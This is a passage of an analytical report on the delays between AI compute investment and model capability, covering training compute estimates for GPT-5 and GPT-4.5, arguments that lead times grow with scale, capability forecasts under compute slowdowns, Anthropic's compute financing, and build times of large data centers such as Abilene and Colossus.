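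You's forecast in the Transformer article, that there would be no new pretraining run of 1e27 operations until 2027, is an example of a testable claim. If Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 operations for the largest models of 2026 is right, the forecast was too late by some months, probably because You overestimated how long companies would need to gather enough chips or how reluctant they would be to use them on one run.

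### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best example of a gain that did not depend on a larger final training run. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is about 5e25 operations, only about two and a half times that of GPT-4, which came out more than two years earlier. The total was likely under 1e26. Another hundredfold step like the earlier ones would have required roughly 1e27. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest account of why this didn't happen.

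Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit speed, those ranges imply 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 operations. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure, 6.4e25, which it marks as a low-precision estimate. Epoch AI inferred many entries on that list from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 figure was inferred this way, it would be too low for a model that performed unusually poorly for its compute, so the hardware-based estimate is probably more reliable.

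The explanation for GPT-5 starts with companies' low spending on post-training. Until about September 2024, most companies used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pretraining compute would add $400 million, while tripling post-training compute would add $4 million.

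Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a company get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match the $202 million model. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate is based on limited data. Still, a saving anywhere near that large would explain how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search with a cheaper training run.

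OpenAI could in principle have used at least as much training compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, either by applying its new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself or by giving a smaller model much more post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the chips for experiments. Reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more with a large model, and people first have to design and collect the tasks for it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because a company can also compress a large model into a smaller one after training it.

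OpenAI did face a shortage of chips. In the Transformer article, You estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed around half of them for three months to do a training run of 1e27 operations. By another estimate in the same article, serving customers took 44% of its compute. That left about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, so a single run would have used nearly all of them and left almost none for experiments, an idea You called "pretty irresponsible". Delay therefore helps explain why OpenAI limited the training compute for GPT-5, though the model still improved because of better methods.

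Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $200 million in eight months, and after that each tripling costs as much as tripling pretraining would. Epoch AI did not expect the trend to last much more than a year. It also noted that OpenAI would soon have many more chips, but warned that a shortage of good data or training tasks could hold back larger runs.

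*超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its large Texas cluster to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits the model to its combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

### How far reallocation can go

A lab can shift chips it already has into training, as OpenAI did when it put more computing power into post-training. Its total computing power was growing about fourfold a year, or 1.6-fold in four months. Its post-training compute grew tenfold in the same four months, so most of that compute must have come from chips that OpenAI already had and would otherwise have used for something else.

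A lab can shift computing power from experiments to final training runs, but only up to a limit, which can be roughly estimated from the size of those runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024. Doubling that share would have given OpenAI as much additional training compute as six months of fourfold annual growth. Putting the entire budget into final runs would have equaled about 20 months of growth, and OpenAI could have done this only once. Reallocation can therefore hide a construction delay of a year or so, but it can't replace construction for long, and it reduces the experiments that lead to new methods.

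A developer can also avoid the wait for construction by renting capacity, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic. The tenant waits only as long as it takes to sign a contract and move in, although someone had to order the chips and construct the building earlier.

### Several delays at once

Pretraining and reinforcement learning already need separate delays, as with GPT-5.1, and methods add a third. Write P for the compute that goes into pretraining, R for the compute that goes into post-training, and M for the methods in use. The capability of a model released at time t then depends on

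P(t − L₁), R(t − L₂) and M(t − L₃),

and the three delays can differ by a year or more. If GPT-5 also used GPT-4o's base model, its pretraining was more than 18 months old when it came out in August 2025. The reasoning methods were about 11 months old. Much of the post-training compute was probably more recent still, given how fast companies were increasing it.

Someone who looked only at pretraining would have concluded in August 2025 that capability had risen with no increase in inputs for a year and a half. Even when all the inputs are counted, the right delay depends on the input. Applying Alderson's 12-month delay to everything would have meant looking for the cause of GPT-5's gains in the chips running in August 2024, before the main cause had appeared. Denain and Wu match a company's spending on research and development compute to the models it released one quarter later, which is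 reasonable for chips already in use but far too short for money just committed to a construction contract.

These inputs are also hard to separate. Epoch AI raises the possibility that OpenAI could use a large model such as GPT-4.5 to write training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller model's total. If so, some of the compute from a training run in mid-2024 could count towards a model released under a different name a year later.

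### Methods need chips too

Supporters of the delay view can fairly reply that finding better methods also requires chips ordered earlier, because researchers have to test many ideas, most of which fail. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it bets on a large run. A gain from a new method may therefore take longer to reach users, measured from the chip order, than a gain from a bigger cluster, because the experiments come before the training run.

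Spending figures support the reply. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. Both figures are rough. The 2024 figure adds $3 billion for training to $2 billion for research, and the $2 billion is a guess because OpenAI had reported a research compute cost of $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. The numbers came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over.

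Smaller companies also spend most of their research and development compute budgets on experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on this compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computing work than of the spending, because chips sit idle between trials and when jobs fail.

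Extra researchers don't seem to be a good substitute for chips. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands, and Wiblin sees no sign that this radically sped up its progress. He infers from the document Anthropic published with Mythos that the company considers compute much more important to its research than the number of staff.

The reply works better for the industry as a whole than for any one company, because methods spread. A developer behind the leaders can read their papers, hear rumors, study their models' behavior or train on their outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A company that learns this way benefits from experiments run on someone else's chips, so it should be able to devote more of its own compute to final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's,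 and MiniMax's drops to about 12% as well if Denain and Wu leave out its video models.

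## The view that delays grow with scale and will slow progress

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the delay grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a lab's compute. If they are right, the growing delay will slow AI progress. Nesov and Alderson instead treat the delay as a wait of a year or two, after which models reflect the spending.

Edelman and Ho argue that investors prefer to fund AI in steps. A thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn, so investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investing in steps to become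 slower because the results of each step will take longer to arrive, as each larger step depends on something that takes longer to build.

### What a tenfold increase runs into

| A lab's investment in compute | What the lab has to wait for | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
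| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The shorter estimates come from ordinary purchases. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. Estimates for expanding chip production are longer. Equipment for upgrading a factory, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the chipmaker then has to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips. A $300 billion investment might require tens of millions of chips or more, while TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, so chipmakers would have to build new factories. TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to construct, and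 permits can add more time.

Sequoia Capital had already described one of these jumps in 2024. Training a model used to take 6 to 12 months in an existing data center. Once a cluster needed its own building, construction added 18 to 24 months before training could start.

A straight line through the midpoints of the table's ranges does rise by about a year per tenfold increase, but without the new chip factory it rises by only about nine months. Edelman and Ho are also inconsistent about the figure. Near the end of the essay, they consider whether the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold, which treats eight months as their estimate.

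Edelman and Ho count lead time up to a model's deployment, but nearly all the figures in the table are delivery and construction times. Including training and testing would lengthen the lead time in every row. But if they take equally long at every scale, lead time would still grow by the same amount with each tenfold increase in scale.

### How 2030 becomes 2035

Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that pace they would expect a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they expect it around 2035.

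The first date is easy to check. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion at 2.2× a year takes

log(1000/15) / log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years,

which leads to early 2031. The increase is 67-fold, or about 1.8 tenfolds, so adding one year per tenfold would postpone the cluster by 1.8 years, to late 2032. Reaching 2035 requires the delays to accumulate from step to step.

If OpenAI grows in steps of 2.2×, each of which took a year in 2025, and investors will not pay for a step until they have seen the results of the previous one, then each step takes a year plus the lead time that growth has added since 2025. Edelman and Ho say only that the delays accumulate, but calculating them this way gives the same date as theirs.

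| Compute at the start of the step | Length of the step | Compute at the end | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 1.0 years | $33 billion | September 2026 |
| $33 billion | 1.3 years | $73 billion | Early 2028 |
| $73 billion | 1.7 years | $160 billion | September 2029 |
| $160 billion | 2.0 years | $351 billion | Fall 2031 |
| $351 billion | 2.4 years | $773 billion | Early 2034 |
| $773 billion | 0.9 years (part of a step) | $1 trillion | Around the start of 2035 |

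The date depends heavily on whether investors wait for results. If a lab can order its next data centers before the last ones have shown results, growth drops once, from 2.2× to about 1.8× a year, and stays there. If it has to wait, growth keeps falling, to 1.4× a year by the fifth step. The same calculation gives late 2033 if each tenfold increase adds eight months of delay, and spring 2032 if it adds four.

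The starting growth rate is also weakly supported. Edelman and Ho get 2.2× a year from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. They have only two data points, and they apply the growth rate of a flow to a stock. Spending also understates growth in computing power, because a dollar buys more of it each year. OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents grew about fourfold a year over the same period.

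### Paying to go faster

A company in a hurry can pay extra for speed. Edelman and Ho acknowledge this, but say there is little evidence about how much time the extra money saves.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, quantifies the tradeoff. Its default adjustment time for compute is two years, with a plausible range of one to four. The adjustment time determines how fast the world can add chips before each one becomes much more expensive, and is not a waiting period. The default comes from a sample of 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

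In the model, if the world adds chips at a yearly rate r, measured as a fraction of the existing stock, the average chip costs

((1 + 2r)⁴ − 1) / 8r

times its normal price. Adding 10% a year raises the price by about a third. Adding 100% a year makes each chip ten times as expensive.

These default settings look much too pessimistic. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, which corresponds to an r of about 1.1 and a price nearly 12 times normal. About 13 million H100-equivalents joined the stock that year. They would cost $400 billion at *GATE*'s base price of roughly $30,000 each, and almost $5 trillion at 12 times that price. The whole industry's spending was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. TSMC and its suppliers evidently expanded more easily than you would expect from the history of chip factories, perhaps because they could still give AI chips a larger share of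 existing factories. They can't do that forever, so the calculation is weak evidence about the $300 billion row in Edelman and Ho's table.

### From slower compute to slower progress

The effect of a compute slowdown depends on how closely capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) concludes that the growth rate of capability is proportional to the growth rate of compute. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

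Their theory has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the methods:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how methods improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which take an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Now suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

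γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, and seven-month doublings become fourteen-month doublings.

In this theory, better methods do not reduce the slowdown, because they also depend on compute. The theory leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do AI research so well that progress speeds up without more chips. Its main version also leaves out human researchers. With them included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

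Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, a logarithmic chart of time horizon against training compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between models. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. By this estimate γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

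The test is weak, as the authors say. It covers only two families, and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. A curve that allows for this fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and under it tasks that take a person a week would arrive seven years behind the trend instead of two.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth continues at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins. The forecast does not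 directly use Edelman and Ho's lead times, so it describes what a slowdown would do but is not evidence that lead times will cause one.

The forecast also assumes that new compute turns into deployed models immediately. This assumption appears only in a footnote, but it makes a big difference to the dates. Suppose a milestone is three years away at the current pace, and the growth of compute halves one year from now. With no delay, models improve at full speed for one year, then take four years to make the remaining two years' worth of progress at half speed, so the milestone arrives after five years. If models reflect the compute of a year earlier, they improve at full speed for two years and the milestone arrives after four. With a two-year delay, it still arrives after three years, because the slowdown has not reached the models yet.

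The forecast's rounded dates put one-month tasks in 2029 if compute growth doesn't slow, only about a year after OpenAI's slowdown is expected to begin. A six-month delay between using compute and releasing a model would halve the four-year slip, moving the date from 2033 to 2031, and a one-year delay would remove it. Later milestones would still slip, but by less than the forecast shows. People who watch only the models would also notice the slowdown late, and might take 2028's good results as proof that it wasn't happening.

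### Buying compute before anyone knows the demand

Labs have their own reason to hold back on compute, even when they expect enormous demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so the company had to decide soon how much compute it would want at the end of 2027.

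If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion a year by then, and Anthropic could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if it did and revenue reached only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. At fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly compute cost. Anthropic therefore buys much less compute than it would need in the best case, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

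Longer lead times make this problem worse. The gap between fivefold and tenfold annual growth is a factor of two after one year, four after two years and 16 after four years, which is about how long a new chip factory takes to build. A cautious buyer that plans for the lower figure will therefore order a smaller share of what it might need as lead times grow. This could slow the growth of compute even if investors were willing to pay for every step in advance.

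Amodei's guesses were too low. In December 2025, he did not know whether the next year's revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. By May 2026, annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion. Revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, or roughly tripled in three months. Amodei said that Anthropic had prepared carefully for tenfold growth and blamed its shortage of compute on the unexpected demand, as VentureBeat reported. This slightly overstates the planning, since he had told Patel in February that the compute Anthropic had bought would not cover a full tenfold increase.

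A wrong demand forecast also changes how much compute goes into the next model. Amodei gave Patel an example with invented numbers: a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for customers and half for training. If demand is lower than expected, the lab loses money but has more chips left for research, so it trains stronger models. If demand is higher, it makes a larger profit but has less compute for research. The lab fixes its total compute a year or two ahead, but the share used for training depends on demand, so two labs that placed identical orders could release quite different models.

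Anthropic dealt with its shortage partly by renting. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the company's stock market filing, which shows that it spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, at a higher price than under its long-term contracts. Two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice. In Edelman and Ho's table, the most that can be rented with almost no wait is about $30 million. A lab can evidently rent far more than that when another company has chips to spare, but it can't count on keeping them.

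Anthropic has taken on the long commitments that Amodei worried about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). However, $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated.

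### Lenders who did not wait

Anthropic's financing is the best evidence against Edelman and Ho's view that investors are cautious. The company announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the program. Lenders agreed to much of it before revenue rose sharply in 2026, without asking to see what the first tenth of the compute would earn.

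However, the lenders were also relying on Anthropic's suppliers. Of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for Google's chips, $30 billion is backed by Broadcom, which helps make the chips and would cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to the data centers. Suppliers' willingness to carry this risk may therefore matter more than investors' patience.

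The lenders pay in about 16 installments over a little more than a year. But each payment follows the delivery of equipment, which the lenders can seize if Anthropic defaults, and does not depend on how well Anthropic's models sell. This arrangement is closer to the version of the argument in which orders overlap and growth drops once than to the version that leads to 2035.

The program also avoids some of the longer lead times by spreading its data centers over five sites, which five developers can build at the same time. The largest has 430 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment and $5.7 billion of debt, and the smallest has 168 megawatts and $1.3 billion. The program belongs in the table's rows for $30 billion and above, but each site is closer to the row for an ordinary data center, which takes one to two years. Using separate sites works less well for a training run that needs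 all its chips in one place, and it doesn't shorten the time needed to build chip factories, since almost every lab depends on TSMC.

Edelman and Ho expected a slowdown, though they saw ways to shorten the delays. They noted that companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days when a project of that size typically takes about two years. They also thought investors might learn to use better benchmarks to predict returns before deployment. Amodei, by contrast, told Patel that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would keep roughly tripling each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. That would cost the industry as a whole several trillion dollars a year.

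It is too early to tell from growth since September 2025 who is right. On Edelman and Ho's numbers, OpenAI would have about $40 billion worth of compute in December 2026 without longer lead times and $38 billion with them, a difference far smaller than the error in any outside estimate. By the end of 2028, it would have about $200 billion worth without longer lead times and $115 billion with them.

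## How long it takes to turn a commitment into a running cluster

Edelman and Ho estimate that a new data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one two to three. Enough large sites have opened since 2024 to check these estimates. xAI's first data center in Memphis was running about four months after work began, while Meta took three and a half years to open the first part of its site in New Albany, Ohio. Much of the difference comes from what each company started with and how it got its electricity, and some comes from which date is counted as the start.

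### Dating a data center from above

Most of the evidence that includes dates comes from Epoch AI's database, which measures the time from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first sign that the site is in operation. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, but detailed ones are sporadic. Epoch AI expects its opening dates to be within three months of the actual dates 80% of the time for the largest sites, and within six months for the others.

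To estimate how much computing equipment a building can run, Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside and measures their fans. The calculation is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to a site's computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from everything else. Total power is usually 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

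Epoch AI calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for one building at Google's Omaha site, based on its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Using the water flow in a permit gives about 212 megawatts. Other estimates are rougher. In principle, the true capacity could be double or half the estimate, but where Epoch AI has had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of that figure. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans to count. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI once mistook condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

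The default of 150 days from finished roof to operation looks short for the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by September 2025 and started running around May 2026, eight months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that one group of buildings took more than seven months at the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

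A building can also look finished but have no power. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that month. Infrared drone video from August showed heat coming from the roof vents of some finished buildings but not others.

### Five sites on the way to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of build times, up to 3.6 years, for sites to reach one gigawatt of total power. The dates for the five sites due to reach that level in 2026 were still forecasts. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later records and converts IT power to total power with Epoch AI's usual multipliers.

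| Site | Construction began | Months to first operation | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | 8 | February 2026 | June 2026, after 15 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | February 2024 | 16 | January 2026 | March 2026, after 25 months |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 16 | July 2026 | November 2026, after 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 2023 | 30 | March 2026 | No known plan to |
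| Prometheus (Meta) | April 2022 | 42 | May 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

None of the five met its forecast. Atlanta is a different case because the site is smaller than Epoch AI had thought. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the finished site at 636 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 890 megawatts in total. The expected opening date was more accurate. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that the site began operation in October 2025.

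Epoch AI's (2025) newsletter listed the analysis behind the forecasts as *Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less*. Of the three sites that have since passed a gigawatt, only Colossus 2 took less than two years.

The database includes a site only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. Its durations therefore come from projects that got well under way, and commitments that never lead to a building don't lengthen the average.

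### Abilene and the choice of start date

Abilene has the most complete record. Land clearing for the first two buildings began on May 31, 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems in June 2025, when Building 1 was nearly finished. Epoch AI thinks three months was long enough to install about 50,000 GPUs, and puts the building in full operation around September 26, 2025, about 16 months after land clearing began.

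Building 2 followed in December, and Buildings 3 and 4 by late May 2026. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, bringing the site to 824 megawatts of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents, at a total cost of $31.2 billion.

That last date is an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to finish. But Epoch AI's timeline now shows Building 3 opening in late May, after eight months, which would move Building 8's opening to late November.

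Even with every opening date settled, the delay at Abilene could be almost anything from three months to four years.

| Counting from | To Building 1 | To all eight buildings |
|---|---|---|
| The site's first substation (2022) | About 3 years | About 4 years |
| Land clearing (May 2024) | 16 months | 29 months |
| The Stargate announcement (January 2025) | 8 months | 21 months |
| First racks delivered (June 2025) | 3 months | 16 months |

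For the project in the first row, a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could power the first two buildings. A developer starting on land without a substation would probably have waited longer.

Stargate is a $500 billion joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Measuring from its announcement also makes the delay at the Abilene site look short, because builders had already been at work there for almost eight months. Abilene was the only one of the eight Stargate sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data that was running. For the other seven, the delay since the announcement had already reached 17 months.

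Sources also disagree about how long New Carlisle took to build. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI dates land clearing to February 2024 and the same seven buildings to June 2025, a span of about 16 months.

The right start date depends on which spending is being measured. The delay before a cluster is running is a few months for servers, which arrive near the end of construction, and well over a year for a lease or a construction contract. The end date depends on which buildings are counted. Abilene's eight buildings took an average of 24 months from first land clearing, so dating the whole $31.2 billion by the opening of Building 1 would place the capacity's arrival eight months too early on average.

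### Colossus in 122 days

xAI took 122 days to build Colossus, its first Memphis data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar timeline, in which work began with a new road on April 24, 2024, and capacity reached 100,000 H100s by September 2, 131 days later.

xAI saved the most time by using an existing building, a closed Electrolux appliance factory described in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. It also brought in mobile generators rather than wait for a full grid connection. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, dates their arrival to June 2024, three months before the first cluster had power. The Greater Memphis Chamber was also able to fast-track approvals, according to Converge Digest's *xAI Activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs*.

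The permanent equipment took far longer. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and the third was not visibly complete and connected until February 2026, 22 months after work began. In September 2025, while xAI was replacing its first chillers with large cooling towers, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's usable capacity by about a quarter, then restored it in November. xAI got its cluster early by running it on temporary equipment and replacing much of it later. This makes sense for a company that wants to start training as soon as possible, but a finished data center of that size takes longer than 122 days to build.

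xAI used much the same approach at Colossus 2, which also began with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The first cluster, of about 110,000 GB200 processors, was running by October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing.

Even xAI missed its most ambitious dates. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site could go from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt in three months, but it took about eight. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts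 of cooling. Epoch AI's figure for that month is 239 megawatts of IT power.

### What sets the pace

Grid connection is usually the slowest step. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center and 5 to 10 years for the work on the power grid. The total time from planning to connection is about 2.5 years in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta, 7 in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam or Tokyo. Average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, so some developers have finished buildings that they can't connect to the grid.

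Companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Natural gas is popular because the plants are relatively cheap, run all day and can be built fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Abilene has its own gas plant and will probably rely more on the grid later. But demand is so high that new turbines are scarce too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites waiting lists of four to seven years.

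Newkirk and colleagues also compared the costs of the grid, on-site gas, and solar panels with batteries across the continental United States, including the value of the computing a company loses while it waits for power. Solar panels and batteries wired for direct current were rarely the cheapest on electricity costs alone, but with the lost computing included, they were the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could open sooner. If that is roughly right, companies are acting rationally when they pay far above the normal price for temporary turbines.

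Putting up a data center quickly helps little if the power isn't ready, as Meta's Prometheus site shows. Meta houses some of its chips there in weatherproof tents. It began clearing land for one group of tents in June 2025, and they had roofs by January 2026. Epoch AI expected this group to start running around the end of November 2026, when the gas plant next to it was due. That is about 18 months after land clearing began, slightly longer than the conventional buildings at Abilene took. Another six tents looked complete by August 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect their power plant until the third quarter of 2028.

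Generating power on site also requires permits, and Oracle's planned Stargate campus in New Mexico has had trouble with nearly all of them, according to filings reviewed in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The developers applied for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one of them could emit 521 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but need the same new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, expect first power in 2029.

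Equipment and inexperience cause smaller delays. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the mechanical and electrical systems took much longer to install. The job took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

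A new chip can also delay the data center being built for it. Core Scientific, which was converting a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on redesigning the infrastructure after Nvidia changed the GB200.

Labor may become the next constraint. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the Abilene site had more than 5,000 workers, and calculates that building 100 gigawatts with the same number of workers per gigawatt would require 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians.

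### Early and late

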